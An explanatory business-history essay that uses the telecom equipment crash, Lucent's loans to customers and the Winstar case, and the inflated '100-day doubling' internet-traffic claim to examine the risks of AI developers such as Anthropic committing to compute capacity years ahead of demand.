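# What the collapse of telecom equipment makers teaches AI firms about betting on demand forecasts

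## Committing to capacity before demand is known

Between 2000 and 2002, makers of telephone and internet network equipment lost most of their value. Lucent in the United States, Nortel in Canada and Marconi in Britain had all expanded to meet a forecast of internet traffic that proved far too high, and several equipment makers had lent customers the money to buy from them. When those customers stopped paying, the makers lost the loans as well as the sales. AI developers also pay for capacity years ahead based on forecasts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

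Telecom equipment makers and AI firms both have to decide how much capacity to add well before they have the orders. An equipment maker needs a year or more to find a site for a new factory, install the machinery and train the staff, and a customer who wants switches now will buy them from a rival whose factory is already running. A contract to build, buy or rent equipment or computing power before anyone knows the demand for it is a **capacity commitment**. The time between making the commitment and being able to use the capacity is the **lead time**.

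AI developers also face long lead times. They need large numbers of specialised chips to train their models and answer users' requests, and the data centres that house those chips need land, cooling and a lot of electricity. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic has committed to buy capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Nobody can predict with much confidence how many people will want to use Claude in 2031, or what they will pay for it.

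Waiting for better information is also risky. Patience, a technology analyst, cites a November 2026 survey in which 62% of companies using Claude reported that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for OpenAI's ChatGPT. Some of that reflects the plans customers chose, so it is weak evidence of a chip shortage. Still, a developer that runs short of compute turns away paying customers, who can go to competitors.

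The cost structure of these businesses adds to the pressure to build early. Gerena's *Beyond the Turmoil* describes the reasoning of a new carrier, a company that runs a telephone or data network. It spends most of its money on cables and switches at the start, and each extra customer then costs little, so it pays to build a large network and fill it fast. This plan is sensible for one carrier but goes wrong when many follow it at once, each counting on the same customers. Describing the late 1990s, the economist Shane Greenstein told Gerena, "You had multiple firms making large, up-front capital investments in an uncoordinated way."

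### How a fixed payment magnifies a forecasting error

A bad forecast does more damage when the buyer can't get out of the contract. A **non-cancellable commitment** is one that the buyer must pay for whether or not it needs what it bought. Anthropic, for example, has promised to spend $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036. If it spends less, it must pay the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions, and it can leave only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, which supplies capacity on Nvidia chips, are much looser. Zinner puts them at up to $120.5 billion, but either company can end them on 90 days' notice after initial periods that run out in early 2027. In a bad year, Anthropic could therefore cancel most of the SpaceX spending.

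An invented example shows the effect. A firm has sales of 20 a year. It expects fast growth, so it signs a non-cancellable contract for capacity that will be ready in three years and will then cost 100 a year. Leave its other costs aside. Three outcomes are possible when the capacity arrives:

| Sales in year three | Yearly growth since signing | Payment due | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 96% | 100 | 50 |
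| 100 | 71% | 100 | 0 |
| 60 | 44% | 100 | −40 |

With sales of 60, the firm has tripled its business in three years, but it is still 40 a year short of covering its payments. If it has 60 in the bank and sales stay flat, the money lasts eighteen months. After that the firm is insolvent, meaning it cannot pay its bills as they fall due. It could try to borrow, but lenders would see the same shortfall and might refuse.

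Suppose that the 100 of capacity was enough to serve sales of 150. Sales of 60 then need only 40 of capacity, so a firm that paid only for what it used would have made a modest profit of 20. With the same forecasting error, a firm that had committed to all 100 would go bankrupt. Even a fairly good forecast can lead a firm to commit to too much capacity. If it forecasts growth of 96% a year and gets 71%, its whole margin is gone. Growth compounds, so a longer lead time widens the gap between the forecast and the result.

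A fixed payment helps a firm whose sales grow faster than its commitments. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was roughly double its revenue in the first half of 2025, as Zinner reports, but 55% of revenue a year later, because sales had grown faster than the cost of the capacity it had already committed to. But Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes much of its compute bill whatever its usage, while many of its business customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been trying to close this gap by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with fixed minimums.

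### Vendor financing in four steps

Some suppliers take on their customers' risk as well as their own through **vendor financing**, which is a loan, guarantee or investment that helps a customer pay for the supplier's products. For example, an equipment maker might lend money to a new carrier with little cash so that the carrier can buy the maker's switches.

1. The equipment maker lends the carrier 100.
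2. The carrier spends the 100 on the equipment maker's switches.
3. The equipment maker books a sale of 100, and its reported revenue rises at once.
4. The carrier must repay the 100, with interest, out of money it has yet to earn from its own customers.

When an equipment maker lends a carrier the money to buy its switches, the cash comes back to the equipment maker, which has exchanged the switches for a promise of repayment. A carrier that prospers will repay the loan, but if the carrier fails, the equipment maker writes off the loan, recovers some second-hand switches at best, and loses the following year's orders from that customer. Managers who judge demand by their own sales will also overestimate it, because their own lending paid for some of those sales.

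The practice was common in the telecom boom. In the Euromoney article *Vendor finance*, Peterson names Nortel, Alcatel, Lucent and Siemens among the suppliers that gave generous credit to established carriers and start-ups alike. They built up billions of dollars in long-term loans, and some lent more recklessly than the banks did. Kevin Buehler, a risk specialist at the consultancy McKinsey, told Peterson that the lending was "rational to some extent", because the suppliers were competing for the next generation of orders. A supplier that refused credit could expect to lose the sale to one that offered it. That defence holds for each supplier separately but not for the industry as a whole, which ended up with a large pile of loans to the same weak customers. By December 2001, carriers had cut their budgets and unsold routers and switches were piling up (CNN Money, 2001).

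A supplier can do much the same thing without lending any money. Broadcom, a chip company, supports the financing of chips for Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, investors led by funds that Apollo manages have committed $34.5 billion of debt, to be paid out in stages as the equipment arrives. It says Broadcom has agreed to step in under set conditions, up to a set maximum. This is a **backstop**, a promise to cover a debt or buy unsold capacity if someone else cannot. Broadcom's possible loss grows as the chips arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays for them.

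### The telecom boom and crash

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened the American telecom industry to competition and required the established local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to newcomers at regulated rates. The Act is usually called deregulation, though Brookings' *Competition and Chaos* (2005) disputes the label because the Act introduced a complicated new set of rules. It drew in hundreds of new local carriers. Investors, who widely believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, bought the carriers' shares and lent them money, and equipment makers also lent them money. The shares of long-distance, wireless and new local carriers rose by 500% or more between 1998 and 2000.

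The carriers spent the money on networks, and the equipment makers expanded to supply them. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) puts the cost of laying fibre-optic cable across the United States at more than $100 billion. Kevin O'Hara, a co-founder of the carrier Level 3, recalled spending about $110 million a week. In Washington, D.C., so many companies were digging up the same streets that the mayor imposed a moratorium on trenching.

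Traffic grew, but supply grew far faster, especially on the long routes between cities, and carriers began cutting prices to compete for customers. According to Gerena, a high-speed link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000, $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002. A carrier that had forecast its volume on that route perfectly but assumed prices would stay at their 2000 level would have taken in about a ninth of the revenue it expected in 2002, while its debts stayed the same size.

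Share prices fell from March 2000, and new funding became scarce as they did. The technology-heavy NASDAQ index dropped from more than 5,000 to about 1,114 in October 2002. Teligent, which was building a wireless network for businesses, ran out of funding before finishing it and went bankrupt. Covad, the last of three nationwide wholesalers of broadband over telephone lines, planned a reorganisation in which bondholders would give up $1.4 billion of debt for 19 cents on the dollar and a 15% stake, according to eWeek's *DSL Failures Illustrate Telecom Act Problems* (2001). Global Crossing, which carried traffic for other carriers, sought protection from its creditors in January 2002, according to Datamation. WorldCom followed on 21 July with what AP described as the biggest corporate bankruptcy in history.

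The Senate Commerce Committee's *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace* (2002) includes testimony from Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecom regulator. He said the commission had dealt with 23 bankruptcies among wireline and fixed wireless carriers since November 2001. He also said the industry had lost nearly 500,000 American jobs and about $2 trillion of market value in two years, and by some estimates still owed nearly $1 trillion.

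WorldCom had also faked billions of dollars of profit, but fraud does not seem to explain the crash. In Powell's timeline, WorldCom's shares had already fallen from the sixties to around $1 the day before the fraud became public. Blame for the 1996 Act has lasted longer. Gerena quotes a September 2002 speech in which Solveig Singleton, a lawyer at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, charged that regulators had led investors to expect protection for weak competitors. Two Columbia University researchers, Robert Atkinson and Eli Noam, had argued the year before that uniform national rules reassured investors and released a flood of cheap capital. The Act may explain part of the boom, but not all of it, because European carriers such as British Telecom and France Telecom, under a milder version of the American rules, also overexpanded and then had to retreat.

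The equipment makers were hurt both by customers who stopped buying and by borrowers who stopped repaying their loans. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that the Standard & Poor's index of communication-equipment manufacturers fell 86% between March 2000 and September 2001, before either Global Crossing or WorldCom filed for bankruptcy.

### AI developers as tenants

The main AI developers in 2026 are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, and Google (maker of Gemini). Google also owns data centres and, like Amazon and Microsoft, rents out computing to other firms. These very large cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, earn far more cash from older businesses than the fibre builders of the 1990s did, as IEEE ComSoc notes, and can absorb some bad guesses about AI.

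OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fall back on, and they rent most of their compute. OpenAI has agreed to pay Oracle, a software and cloud company, for AI servers over several years. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Anthropic will even rent the data centres it plans to run for itself, from partners that will secure the land, power and buildings, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). For now, most of its capacity comes from hyperscalers that also own shares in Anthropic, buy its models and sell AI products of their own. Anthropic has warned investors that these hyperscalers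 could put their own need for compute ahead of Anthropic's.

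## The forecast that internet traffic doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s, many carriers, investors and equipment makers believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. This was about right for 1995 and 1996, when web browsers and flat-rate pricing turned the internet into a mass-market service. From 1997 traffic doubled only about once a year, but people kept repeating the old rate until the crash. In October 1998, Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, two researchers at AT&T Labs, published a correction, *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*. It had little effect, and in 2010 Odlyzko was still trying to explain why.

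### From UUNET to the Commerce Department

The claim got its official standing from *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a report the U.S. Department of Commerce published in April 1998. Its second page states, "Traffic on the Internet has been doubling every 100 days."

For the claim that traffic doubled every 100 days, the department cited a 1997 white paper by the software company Inktomi, which took its data from UUNET, an internet carrier that belonged to WorldCom. The department repeated the claim on page 8, this time as UUNET's own estimate. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), a blog post, mistakenly gives the source as a phone interview with John Osborn of the market research firm JD Power. The department cited that interview in endnote 88 to support a projection about car sales.

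The Inktomi paper quoted Michael O'Dell, UUNET's chief scientist, who also predicted that "Demand will far outstrip supply for the foreseeable future." UUNET sold network capacity, so it gained if customers expected a shortage. Dreazen's 2002 Wall Street Journal article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, found that WorldCom was the only source behind the government reports that used the figure. Most readers never learned where the figure came from. The Associated Press reported it as something "the government said Wednesday".

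According to *off-topic* (Odlyzko, 2010), a message to a mailing list for network engineers, O'Dell and John Sidgmore, who ran WorldCom's internet business, were for most of 1997 to 2001 talking about the capacity of UUNET's own network (the amount of data it could carry) rather than internet traffic (the amount of data actually carried). At a conference in May 1998, Sidgmore indicated that UUNET was gaining market share while the rest of the industry grew more slowly. When Bob Lucky, another industry insider, then asked about traffic, Sidgmore answered about capacity, apparently thinking that was the question.

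Kevin Boyne, UUNET's chief operating officer, was less careful. He told the Washington Post in September 2000 that internet *usage* had doubled every three months for five years. People familiar with the company told Dreazen that it routinely counted fibre capacity as traffic. WorldCom denied misleading anyone, and its senior vice president Vint Cerf, an early architect of the internet, called the figure "an honest characterization of what kind of demand we were seeing".

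The claim doesn't hold up well for capacity either. O'Dell wrote in late 2000 that UUNET's traffic was doubling each year while its capacity grew eightfold. In his 2001 slides *Internet growth myths*, Odlyzko tested this against UUNET's boast that it had enough high-speed line to circle the earth ten times, or about 250,000 miles. If that mileage had grown eightfold in each of the six years since the end of 1994, UUNET would have started with about one mile. (Odlyzko's slide gives an eighth of a mile, which assumes seven years of growth, but one mile is hardly more believable.) UUNET's capacity may have grown eightfold in some years, but not in all of them.

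People outside UUNET turned the claim about its network's capacity into a claim about traffic on the whole internet. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of Level 3, argued to financial analysts that fibre supply could not keep up with demand because internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. Keith Mitchell, chairman of the London Internet Exchange, where carriers hand traffic to one another, said in March 2000 that its traffic doubled every hundred days or so, but the exchange's own website showed that doubling took roughly twice that long. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote in a 2000 book that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. Two years later he told Dreazen that there was never enough traffic to justify the networks.

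### What the traffic records showed

The National Science Foundation funded the internet's main long-distance network, or backbone, until the end of 1994, and engineers measured its traffic closely. It carried 1.0 terabytes (a trillion bytes) in December 1990 and 16.3 in December 1994, so traffic doubled about once a year. By December 1996, US backbone traffic had reached about 1,500 terabytes a month, according to *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001). That is a ninetyfold rise in two years, or a doubling about every 112 days. UUNET's figure of 100 days was therefore close to the truth for 1995 and 1996.

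After that, the growth rate fell back. The table compares Coffman and Odlyzko's estimates with what traffic would have been if it had kept doubling every 100 days from December 1996.

| December | Estimated US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
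| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows by a factor of about 12.5 in a year (2^3.65, since a year contains 3.65 such periods) and nearly 2,000 in three years. Traffic that doubles once a year grows by a factor of 8 in three years. A carrier that planned three years ahead at the 100-day rate would have expected about 250 times the traffic that annual doubling produced.

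The estimates are rough, because carriers did not publish their traffic figures after 1994. For December 1997, Coffman and Odlyzko started from the published totals of the public exchange points, which together carried about 1,200 terabytes a month. They guessed that half of all backbone traffic stayed within a single carrier's network, and that 40% of the rest passed through private connections between carriers. That left 30% for the public exchanges, which implies a total of about 4,000 terabytes. Either guess could be well off. But for traffic to have doubled every 100 days, the 1997 estimate would have to be nearly five times too low, and the 2000 estimate more than a thousand times too low.

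Networks with good records also showed slower growth. Internet traffic at Telstra, the main Australian carrier, almost exactly doubled each year from November 1997 to November 2000. On the link from the United States to SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, traffic grew by 88% a year between 1996 and early 2001.

Simple arithmetic would have been enough to reject the claim. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that doubling every three months for six years, starting in late 1994, would have multiplied traffic nearly 17 million times. Even with a generous count of 500 million users, that would average about 1.5 million bits per second per user, day and night. Most users had modems limited to 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day.

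Coffman and Odlyzko found that traffic growth dropped in 1997, three years before the crash, and then stayed steady. This contradicts analysts who later blamed the crash on a sudden slowdown in traffic. Odlyzko (2002) estimated that backbone traffic in December 2001 was 40,000 to 70,000 terabytes a month, double the year before. Equipment makers had lost most of their value by then, even though demand for the internet was still growing.

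### Why more traffic did not mean more equipment sales

Even with a correct traffic forecast, a firm could badly overestimate sales of cable and switches, partly because the equipment was improving so quickly. Engineers had learned to use wavelength-division multiplexing, which sends many signals down a single glass fibre at once, each on its own wavelength of light. Around 1995, the conventional wisdom was that eight wavelengths per fibre would be enough for the foreseeable future, but the technology soon went far beyond that.

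According to Odlyzko's figures in The Economist, quoted by TaoSecurity, the amount of fibre in the ground rose fivefold in the four years from the beginning of 1998, and the capacity of each strand rose 100-fold. Total capacity could therefore rise 500-fold, but demand for capacity rose only fourfold. Internet traffic doubled every year, which would make a sixteenfold rise over four years. Total demand probably grew less because it includes telephone calls, which grew much more slowly and still made up more than half of US long-distance traffic at the end of 2000.

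Suppose a carrier's traffic did grow sixteenfold over those four years. If each strand could now carry 100 times as much, the carrier could put all its traffic on about a sixth of the strands it had used at the start. It would not need any more cable. It would have to buy new optics, and the companies that made them did well for a while, but as new companies entered the business, competition pushed down the price of that equipment too.

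The spare strands became known as dark fibre, meaning fibre laid but not connected to the lasers and receivers that would light it. By 2002, only 2.7% of the fibre installed across the United States was in use, according to figures Dreazen cites from the research firm TeleGeography. Some of the excess was sensible, since digging a second trench later costs far more than adding strands to a cable. But even the lit fibres had spare capacity, because carriers often used only a few of the available wavelengths. Such a carrier could absorb years of growth without ordering more cable.

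Bandwidth prices also fell, by an average of 65% in each of the two years before Dreazen's article. A carrier whose traffic doubled in a year while its price fell 65% would take in 70% of the previous year's revenue (2 × 0.35 = 0.70). After two such years, its revenue would have fallen by about half. The same arithmetic applies to any business whose price per unit falls as its volume grows, including one that sells AI use.

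Traffic was a poor guide to revenue. At the end of 2000, American mobile phone calls produced about 1,500 terabytes a month, a small fraction of what the internet backbones carried. Yet Coffman and Odlyzko put the mobile industry's revenue at $49 billion a year, compared with less than $25 billion for internet access.

The optimists answered that cheap capacity would create its own demand. "No matter how much bandwidth is available, it will get used," wrote Jack Grubman, a telecom analyst at the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney, in April 1998. On 28 May, JANET, the British academic network, doubled its link to the United States. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily records and found that traffic from the United States had risen by less than a third. On weekdays it filled about a third of the link, down from nearly 60% before the upgrade. JANET's own announcement, soon after the upgrade,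 had seemed to support the optimists because it reported that afternoon use had passed 80 of the available 90 megabits per second.

Odlyzko thought capacity would grow faster than traffic, because people want quick responses and will pay for a fast link that sits idle most of the time. SWITCH's capacity across the Atlantic grew 165% a year while its traffic grew 88%. Equipment makers could therefore reasonably expect to sell more than traffic growth alone would require, but this did not justify expecting carriers to use a 500-fold increase.

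### Why the corrections changed so little

In their 1998 article, Coffman and Odlyzko called the Commerce Department's report inaccurate because it relied on a brief period of unusual growth. They also pointed out that two of Sidgmore's claims were hard to reconcile. In an interview early that year, he had said that WorldCom's internet revenue was doubling each year while the bandwidth of UUNET's links grew tenfold. UUNET had not cut its prices, so its revenue should have grown much faster than that. Coffman and Odlyzko published a longer paper with more data in July 2000, before Boyne and Crowe made their claims.

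The claim was hard to check partly because public data was scarce. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, noted that there were no real figures after the government's backbone shut down in 1995, and that the true growth rate took about five years to come out. Critics had to rely on estimates, while the company that had made the claim had the best view of the biggest network.

But plenty of people in the industry could see that the number was wrong. In August 2010 Odlyzko asked members of the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list, which many network engineers read, what they had believed at the time. He later told the list that the answers fell roughly into two camps. People who had joined the industry late, especially at small firms, tended to take the claim seriously, often because they had seen similar growth themselves. Joe Hamelin, who had worked at a web company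 called Flying Crocodile, recalled its outgoing traffic rising from one megabit per second to more than a thousand in two years.

Those who had worked at large networks since the early 1990s were sure by the late 1990s that the claim was false. One described "rolling our eyes" at UUNET's statements. They could see how much traffic UUNET exchanged with their own networks, and they heard from salespeople which customers it was winning. On the list, Dorian Kim put the doubling time at the large carriers at 9 to 14 months, and Jeff Young thought 9 to 12 months was reasonable. Kim had found the 100-day figure a bit high but shrugged it off because it was not wrong by more than a factor of ten.

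People tend to remember their past judgment favourably, and probably fewer of them doubted the forecast in 1999 than said in 2010 that they had. Randy Bush, a veteran engineer, remembered O'Dell saying that traffic doubled every nine months, and reported that O'Dell remembered this too. Odlyzko knew of no record of O'Dell saying so. The Inktomi paper attributed the 100-day claim to O'Dell, and in a talk in May 2000 O'Dell put the doubling time of UUNET's capacity at four months. Still, the 1998 article showed that outsiders with partial data could get the answer right at the time, so insiders with better data may well have done so too.

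Some told Odlyzko that they kept quiet because they did not want to run down a colleague in front of outsiders. Managers at the carrier Genuity decided against going public because customers might conclude that Genuity was losing market share. Others found the claim useful. Engineers could get bigger budgets more easily when people believed internet traffic was exploding, because nobody would look too closely at their plans.

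Late in 2000, managers of WorldNet, AT&T's internet service, called Odlyzko to a meeting. WorldNet was telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year, and customers had noticed that AT&T's own researchers had published a figure of twofold. The managers had not heard of the research. Odlyzko persuaded them, and they agreed to stop repeating the claim. AT&T's own internet traffic was growing fourfold a year, so the correction meant that the company was gaining market share, not losing it as it had thought. Many of those present still seemed disappointed, because the story of falling behind had been a good way to get money from head office.

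In a 2010 paper, Odlyzko argued that gullibility is the main cause of bubbles. That fits the investors and the newcomers, but the replies also describe people who knew better and had no reason to speak up. Odlyzko saw a parallel in network engineers who let top managers go on believing that data networks were congested, which made upgrades easier to justify. Odlyzko wrote of that case, "Few people were lying, but many had incentives to maintain delusions".

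It is harder to say how much of the overbuilding to blame on the number. Odlyzko thought it had surely helped inflate the price of optical networking shares. Kevin Werbach, a former Federal Communications Commission official, was less willing to blame whoever started it, and told Dreazen that "Nobody forced these companies to build so many redundant networks." The equipment makers, at least, had evidence of their own. Some industry veterans had concluded, partly by asking suppliers how much equipment they were delivering to UUNET, that the company was growing more slowly than it said.

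## Lucent: growth targets and loans to customers

Lucent Technologies was the world's largest maker of telecom equipment in 1999, with revenue of $38.3 billion and 153,000 employees. By 2006, its last year as an independent company, these had fallen to $8.8 billion and 29,800. Lazonick (2009), an economist who studied the company with Edward March, a former Lucent engineering director, argues that its growth in the 1990s came mainly from long-standing customers who would soon need much less. Its managers kept promising investors fast growth and lent money to new carriers to help deliver it.

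### Growth from the old customers

AT&T, the former telephone monopoly, had long made its own equipment. In September 1995 it announced that it would split off the equipment business, because Congress was about to open the industry to competition and rival carriers might not want to buy switches from AT&T. The new company, Lucent, sold shares to the public in April 1996, in what was then the largest such offering in the United States. Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, became part of Lucent. Henry Schacht, a retired chairman of the engine maker Cummins, ran the company until October 1997. Richard McGinn, who had spent two decades in AT&T's telephone system, then became chief executive.

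Lucent's revenue grew by more than 17% a year between 1995 and 1999, according to *The rise and demise of Lucent Technologies* (Lazonick and March, 2010). Most of the growth came from AT&T and the regional Bell companies, the local telephone companies that AT&T had given up in 1984. Households wanted second telephone lines for dial-up internet, and the Bell companies bought Lucent's equipment to provide them. The number of copper telephone lines in the United States rose by 8% a year from 1996 to 2000.

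Then broadband arrived, over television cables and through ADSL, which runs over an ordinary telephone line. Households no longer needed a second line. The number of lines began to fall in 2001, and by 2005 there were 6% fewer than in 1996. Internet traffic kept growing, but the Bell companies had less need for the extra lines that had driven Lucent's sales.

Lucent needed new products and new customers. Bell Labs was inventive, but Lucent was slow to turn its inventions into things it could sell, so it bought companies that already had products or said they soon would. Between 1998 and 2000 it made 32 acquisitions for $44.4 billion, paying almost entirely in its own shares. One of them, Ascend, cost $21.4 billion and had annual revenue of less than $1.5 billion. Many of Ascend's executives soon left, some to start competitors. Another acquisition, Chromatis, was developing optical equipment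 for city networks. Redfield (2001), in *Lucent Technologies Research Report*, quotes Lucent's forecast that the Chromatis product would bring in $375 million in 2001 and $1 billion in 2002. Chromatis had produced nothing Lucent could sell when Lucent closed it in August 2001.

A company that pays in shares needs a high share price, and Lucent's depended on meeting the growth targets investors expected. In her book on Lucent, Lisa Endlich found that these expectations "subsumed all other goals", according to a review in MIT Technology Review. *Lucent*, an article in Harvard Business School's student newspaper, The Harbus, describes managers working backwards from Wall Street's expectations to set the company's targets, then discounting equipment heavily to meet them each quarter.

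Endlich defends the managers by arguing that if the share price had lagged, employees would have left for Silicon Valley and Lucent could not have bought the overpriced companies its competitors were buying. That may explain why the managers wanted growth, but not why they expected to get it from customers who couldn't pay.

Lucent's shares peaked at more than $84 in the last quarter of 1999. In January 2000 the company missed its profit forecast. Computerworld's *Lucent Profits Miss Lowered Analyst Estimates* lists customers' trouble financing new equipment among the reasons Lucent gave. McGinn said the manufacturing and demand problems would be over by the end of the next quarter. CNNfn's *Lucent warns on 4Q* (2000) reports that Lucent gave its third profit warning of the year on 10 October. The company expected to earn 17 or 18 cents a share, compared with 24 cents a year earlier and the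 27 cents analysts had forecast. The board dismissed McGinn that month, and Schacht came back to run the company.

### What the $6.7 billion and the $8.1 billion count

When its fiscal year ended on 30 September 2000, Lucent had promised to lend customers up to $6.7 billion and to guarantee up to $1.4 billion that they borrowed from others. Some accounts give the first figure and others the total, $8.1 billion, but customers had actually borrowed about $2.0 billion. The table draws on Lucent Technologies' *Form 10-K* (2001), its annual report to regulators, and on the earlier reports that Redfield quotes.

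| Billions of dollars, 30 September | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans promised | 7.1 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Guarantees promised | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Total promised | 7.5 | 8.1 | 5.3 |
| Already drawn | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Between 2000 and 2001, Lucent cut the amount it had promised to lend customers by a third, but the amount they had borrowed rose by half. Customers probably borrowed from Lucent because banks and bond investors had stopped lending. A supplier that promises loans when business is good may have to pay them out in a downturn, to the customers least able to repay. By September 2001 Lucent had set aside $2.1 billion to cover losses on the $3.0 billion customers had borrowed, so it expected to lose about 70% of that money.

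Lucent's accounts disclosed its lending promises. Redfield, an accountant who published investment research, read the accounts in January 2001 and wrote, "First glance, things look okay here." He rated the shares a strong buy for investors who could stand the risk. The amount customers had drawn had hardly changed in a year, and it looked small next to Lucent's sales of more than $30 billion. But the balance was low partly because one large borrower, Winstar, had just repaid $1.2 billion with money borrowed from banks and other investors. Lucent also tried to sell its customer loans to banks whenever it could. Loans that were sold or refinanced elsewhere dropped out of the balance, but the equipment sales they had financed stayed in Lucent's revenue.

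The amount Lucent set aside for unpaid bills and loans rose quickly, from $66 million in fiscal 1999 to $505 million in 2000 and $2.2 billion in 2001, before falling to $1.3 billion in 2002. About 60% of the 2001 figure came from three customers, including Winstar and One.Tel, an Australian carrier for which Lucent had almost finished building a mobile network.

### Winstar

Winstar sold local and long-distance telephone service and was building a worldwide broadband network. After it went bankrupt, the trustee collecting money for its creditors sued Lucent. A federal appeals court ruled on the case in *In re Winstar Communications* (Sloviter, 2009), relying on facts that a bankruptcy judge had established in a 21-day trial.

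In October 1998 Lucent gave Winstar a $2 billion line of credit, secured by nearly everything Winstar owned. In return, Winstar had to buy 65% of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70% after that, or pay surcharges of up to $3 million a year. Lucent was also supposed to build the network, but it lacked the skills, so a Winstar subsidiary did the work as Lucent's subcontractor. Winstar borrowed from Lucent to pay Lucent for the construction, and Lucent passed the money on to the subsidiary. About $325 million moved this way between January 1999 and October 2000.

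At first the arrangement looked like a success. In May 2000 a group of banks lent Winstar $1.15 billion. With this and other money it had raised, Winstar paid back the $1.2 billion it owed Lucent. Lucent could have stopped there, with its sales made and its loans repaid. To keep a good customer, it opened a second $2 billion line on the same day, of which Winstar could owe up to $1 billion at any one time. This time it did not have a claim on all of Winstar's assets, but it did get some protection:

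- Winstar could not spend more than $1.3 billion a year on its network.
- If Winstar owed more than $500 million, Lucent could issue a notice requiring it to refinance the debt.
- If the banks lent Winstar more, the extra money had to go to Lucent.

Lucent's sales staff then pressed Winstar to buy more whenever Lucent needed better quarterly results. In the last month of a quarter, Winstar bought on average eight times as much from Lucent as in other months. Some of the goods never left Lucent's warehouse, and some of the orders did not clearly identify what Winstar was buying.

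The largest of these deals came in September 2000. Lucent's managers knew that Winstar's executives were "vehement that they are out of money". Lucent first proposed a $25 million software purchase, which grew to $135 million within nine days. Winstar paid the full list price, although its contract entitled it to a discount, and less than $20 million of the software was of any value to it. David Ackerman, the Winstar executive who arranged the deal, thought he could get "close to their number without being totally stupid". Lucent in effect funded the purchase by agreeing to give Winstar credits, dated after the quarter had ended, and to pay them before the software bill came due.

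These purchases pushed Winstar's debt to Lucent above $500 million and its spending above the agreed limit. Lucent could now issue the refinancing notice, which the bankruptcy court called "the equivalent of a financial death knell", but it chose to wait. Siemens, a German competitor of Lucent's, had agreed to lend Winstar $200 million, and private investors were about to put in $270 million. Winstar asked to keep all or half of the Siemens money, but Lucent refused and threatened to stop lending. The Siemens loan closed on 7 December 2000, and Winstar wired $188.2 million to Lucent the same day.

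In March 2001 Winstar's subsidiary billed Lucent about $62 million for construction work, and Lucent refused to pay. Winstar filed for bankruptcy on 18 April. The Lucent equipment it had bought for about $244 million eventually sold for a small fraction of that price.

### What the appeals court upheld

When an American company goes bankrupt, its trustee can usually recover debt payments the company made in the previous 90 days, so that no creditor gains by being paid first. Winstar had paid Lucent 132 days before filing, but the trustee could go back a year if Lucent counted as an "insider", a category that includes directors, officers and anyone who controls the company.

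Lucent argued that it was not an insider because it did not run Winstar day to day. It said it had only bargained hard and used its contract rights, and that Winstar's managers had chosen for themselves to keep their main supplier happy. Some evidence supported this. Lucent had paid for more of other companies' equipment than it had to, and it had kept the construction loop going partly because the accounting suited Winstar. The bankruptcy judge had also found Winstar's own conduct at times no less questionable than Lucent's.

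The appeals court agreed with Lucent that a creditor must have actual control to count as a "person in control" of a company. But it held that a creditor without control can still be an insider if it has a close relationship with the debtor and the two do not deal at arm's length, meaning as independent parties looking after their own interests. It concluded that Lucent met this test. The bankruptcy court had found that Lucent "treated Winstar as a captive buyer for Lucent's goods". The appeals court quoted and relied on that factual finding, but did not separately decide whether Lucent controlled Winstar.

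The court therefore upheld the order that Lucent return the $188.2 million. It also upheld damages of about $62 million for the construction bill that Lucent had refused to pay. It confirmed that Lucent's claim of roughly $900 million against what remained of Winstar ranked behind the claims of the other creditors. But it overturned the part of the lower courts' orders that also put Lucent behind the investors who had bought $270 million of Winstar's shares. Sloviter wrote that the bankruptcy code does not allow a court to rank a creditor below shareholders.

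### The revenue that the SEC challenged

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Lucent in May 2004, alleging that it had improperly recorded about $1.148 billion of revenue in fiscal 2000. Lucent settled without admitting or denying the charge, and paid a $25 million penalty for failing to cooperate with the investigation. The SEC (2004) also charged nine current or former Lucent staff and Ackerman of Winstar. Three of the Lucent staff settled at the same time.

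The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2005) divides the $1.148 billion total into two parts. Lucent recorded $511 million in the right year but in too early a quarter, and should not have recorded the other $637 million that year at all. Lucent had already found all of the $637 million itself. It announced corrections of $679 million in November and December 2000, and its shares fell about 16% after the first announcement and 13% after the second. The $1.148 billion was about 3% of Lucent's sales for the year, but the profit on it inflated pre-tax income by 16%.

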